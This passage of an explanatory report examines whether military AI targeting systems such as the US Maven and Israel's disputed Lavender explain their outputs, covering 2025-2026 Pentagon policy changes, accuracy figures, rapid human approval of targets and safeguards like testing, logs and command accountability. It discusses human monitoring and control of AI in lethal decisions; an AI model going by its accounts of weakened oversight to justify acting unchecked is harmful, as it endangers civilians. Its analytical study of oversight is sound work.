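| Developer | Where the training data came from, which design choices the team made, and the known limits |
| Tester | How the system performs in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it |
| Commander | What the system can do in this operation, when not to use it, and what the law allows |
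| Operator | What the display means, what the system is doing, and how to stop it |

Only the developer and the tester would normally have the time and access to use SHAP or a saliency map.

### The US changes of 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon's 2023 rewrite of the directive was modest. According to Breaking Defense, the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, with the addition of ethical principles, a flowchart for reviews and a new working group. A defence official quoted by DoD ManTech called it "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) considered it inadequate, partly because officials could waive the senior review that autonomous weapons normally need.

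Larger changes followed. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved its chief AI office, which oversees Responsible AI, down a level, so the office no longer reports directly to the deputy secretary. Until January 2026, Responsible AI meant putting the ethical principles, including traceability, into practice. That month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by Congress's audit office, the term now means using models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. The strategy also made a model's "objectivity" a main criterion for buying it.

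The strategy did not repeal those principles, and GAO still treats them as the basis of the Pentagon's approach. But Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* interprets the new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models as a sign that the department would reassess earlier restraints. In a dispute over permitted uses rather than explainability, the Pentagon acted against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026 after it refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

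President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* on 5 June 2026. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year after that. It also calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but does not use the words "explainable" or "traceable".

Controllability is the nearest of the four terms. The memorandum defines it as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it. If a detector starts to mark farm tractors as missile launchers, a unit that notices the errors and switches the detector off has controlled it, even if nobody knows what caused them. This kind of control protects a tractor driver only if the unit notices the errors in time.

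The memorandum also cancelled NSM-25, a Biden-era memorandum, and its associated guidance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says NSM-25 had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC objects that the new memorandum tells agencies to respect constitutional rights but gives them little information on how. Agencies must now align their policies with the new memorandum, so the traceability principle could still change or disappear.

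It is also unclear how far the directive applies to software like Maven, which proposes targets but does not fire weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the software kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system, and that this would require a new definition. An article in *Just Security*, a law and policy journal, also calls for tighter definitions, but not a wholesale overhaul. If the update leaves the definitions unchanged, the clearest US requirement for explainable technology may still not cover the software that most influences the choice of targets.

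### What Maven shows its users

Maven has two main parts. One is a set of computer-vision models that, according to GAO, detect and identify objects in imagery and video. They help commands locate objects and direct analysts to unusual activity in near real time. The other is the Maven Smart System, software from Palantir that shows detections on a map alongside other intelligence.

In May 2025 Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's computer-vision work, said that Maven had more than 20,000 active users. This figure is a poor guide to how many people approve strikes, since staff can also use the map just to follow events. It also predates the US campaign against Iran in 2026, so current use may be much greater. Also in May 2025, the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's contract from $480 million to about $1.3 billion. NATO bought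 its own version of Maven that spring, so NATO's explainability principle now applies to a form of the system.

The journalist Katrina Manson described Maven's screen for Bloomberg in February 2024. Yellow boxes mark possible targets, while blue ones mark friendly forces or places that troops must not strike. Detection models normally also produce a confidence score for each box, but not every Maven user necessarily sees it.

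As in radiology, a box marks where the object is but does not explain why the network classified it as a tank. GAO's description of Maven mentions no heat map or list of the features that mattered. But the description is only two sentences long and could easily have left these out, so Maven may offer more than the public record shows.

For many detections, the source image is a better check than any heat map. An analyst who sees a tank in the picture does not need to know which pixels led the software to detect it. This works less well when the image is poor. Manson reported that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, and that Maven's figure fell below 30% in snow. The snow figure came from testing, not from an explanation method, and it gives operators who know it a good reason to distrust Maven's detections on snowy days.

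The image also cannot show whether the object is a lawful target, because it may show a building clearly without showing who is inside or what they use it for. A deadly strike on a school in Iran drew attention to this question in 2026, when the Pentagon was already promoting AI for targeting. The strike does not by itself prove that software proposed the school as a target. But an up-to-date record of protected sites might have identified the building as a school, which even a perfect explanation of why a detector recognised "building" would not have done.

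Speed limits how much a person can check. One targeting officer told Manson that Maven made it possible to approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour, or one every two minutes, without it. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in 2024 that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps using Maven had matched a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Maven saved some of that time by sparing staff from copying data between systems, which required no judgment, but some of the 2,000 people presumably also noticed mistakes.

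### The dispute over Israel's Lavender system

The most detailed account of officers checking AI target recommendations comes from Israel, and the Israeli military disputes it. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the military used a system called Lavender to rate how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group. The rating used signs such as sharing a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets.

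According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. The main check was that the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. Abraham reported that officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen the person.

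The officers also said that the military had checked a sample of several hundred people by hand and found the system right in about 90% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Neither the accuracy rate nor a check of a person's sex would show which people those were.

The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the conditions of international law and the military's own further restrictions.

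The two accounts partly cover different things, since the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they did under pressure. But they conflict on whether Lavender rated people. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the officers spoke anonymously and there is no outside access to the software or to records of how long each check took. The accounts of six officers also can't establish how every unit worked.

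If the officers are right, Lavender needed explanations much more than Maven does. A reviewer cannot tell from a man's photograph whether his membership score is correct. One officer pointed out that a person Lavender had marked might give his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. If an explanation had listed the phone as the top factor, the reviewer would at least have known to check who was carrying it.

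### When there is little time to explain

A crew defending a ship against missiles may have only seconds to act. That is too little time to review an explanation, as the FDA also holds for urgent medical alerts. The justification for trusting the system then has to come from work that people do before and after the attack:

- **Testing** measures how often the system is right in various conditions, as with Maven in snow, so that commanders can decide in advance where to use it.
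- **Training** teaches operators its typical mistakes. In an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much, so a short briefing may be worse than it looks.
- **Logs** preserve the image, the version of the model, its output and the name of the person who approved the attack. Investigators can later run the same image through the same model, cover part of it and see whether the detection disappears.
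- **The chain of command** makes a named person answerable for the attack, whatever the software recommended.

These safeguards can be more effective than an on-screen explanation. In the X-ray trial, heat maps did not clearly stop a biased model from misleading doctors, and there is little reason to expect explanations to work better for a gunner under fire.

NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports on a GAO survey of ten officials, each involved in building a different military AI project, including systems that recognise targets. Six officials had identified risks in using their system in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's Responsible AI tenets, six guidelines from 2021 that cover matters such as verification and real-time monitoring. Three did not know whether anyone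 would continuously monitor their system after deployment.

Ten projects are too few for percentages to be meaningful, and some were at an early stage. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets are only a memo, not a formal instruction. The division that helps teams apply them had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. Hegseth had said in January that the risks of moving too slowly outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

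Critics also doubt human approval, the last safeguard before an attack. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a September hearing at which witnesses told Congress that approval may not amount to control, because AI recommendations leave less time to intervene. Someone who approves 80 targets an hour is accountable for each of them, even though they may not have been able to refuse any.

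### Why this target

Even if a military tests its software, fully trains its operators, keeps complete logs and has a commander approve each strike, it may still not know why the software proposed a particular target. Suppose a detector that was right nine times out of ten in tests marks a truck as a missile launcher. It might have responded to the shape of a launch tube, or to a patch of bare ground like those where most launchers in its training images were parked. In the second case it will also mark water tankers on bare ground, and nobody in the chain of command has a reason to suspect the error.

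The objection is right about what general evidence leaves out, but an explanation would not necessarily supply it during an attack. A heat map over the truck could cover both the tube and the ground. In DARPA's video study, people made fewer errors when a true explanation led them straight to evidence they could check, and a military explanation would need to do the same. People could check a statement such as "This phone was at the launch site on Tuesday", but not a score of 0.87 with three coloured bars.

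The argument from urgency is also much weaker for planned attacks. The missile crew cannot wait, but a commander planning to strike a man at his home often can, so a 20-second check there reflects a decision about staffing and pace. It would be reasonable to require the specific reasons, with the underlying intelligence, whenever the military sets the schedule. For urgent defence, testers could check the detector's reasons beforehand by running it on trucks with and without launch tubes and on different kinds of ground.

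### What military users think

The people who answered GAO's questions build AI systems but do not operate them. Openly published surveys of officers tend to ask about trust in general. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer and researcher, surveyed officers at two US war colleges and reported in 2023 that they could support AI-enabled drones without trusting them. Use of a system therefore may not mean confidence in it. The finding does not show whether targeting officers read explanations, ignore them or have none to read.

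Abraham's interviews reflect daily practice more closely, but they concern one disputed system, and officers who talk to a critical magazine are unlikely to be typical. The best evidence would come from a trial in which operators judge realistic targets with and without explanations, as clinicians did with patients in the X-ray trial, though a military might keep the results secret.

### What secrecy hides

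Most US federal agencies must publish an annual inventory of their AI uses, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The 2026 memorandum orders a separate policy for national security systems. The policy's reporting requirements should resemble the civilian ones where appropriate, but reports to officials need not be made public. The memorandum also provides for a classified annex, so some of the rules may be secret too.

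Officials told GAO that the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. An earlier count, from 2021, found 685 unclassified projects. Because one project can serve several uses, comparing the two totals does not show whether military AI grew or shrank. In 2022, GAO told the Pentagon to improve the way it compiled its inventory. Neither total shows how many systems explain their outputs, or to whom.

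Some of this secrecy is justified. If a published heat map showed that a detector recognises tanks by their gun barrels, an enemy would cover the barrels, so an explanation can be more sensitive than the detection itself. But that risk does not justify withholding explanations from the tester who approves the system or the officer who relies on it. The Pentagon could also disclose whether Maven's users see any reasons for a detection, and whether it has tested their decisions with and without those reasons. Neither disclosure would reveal what the detector looks for.
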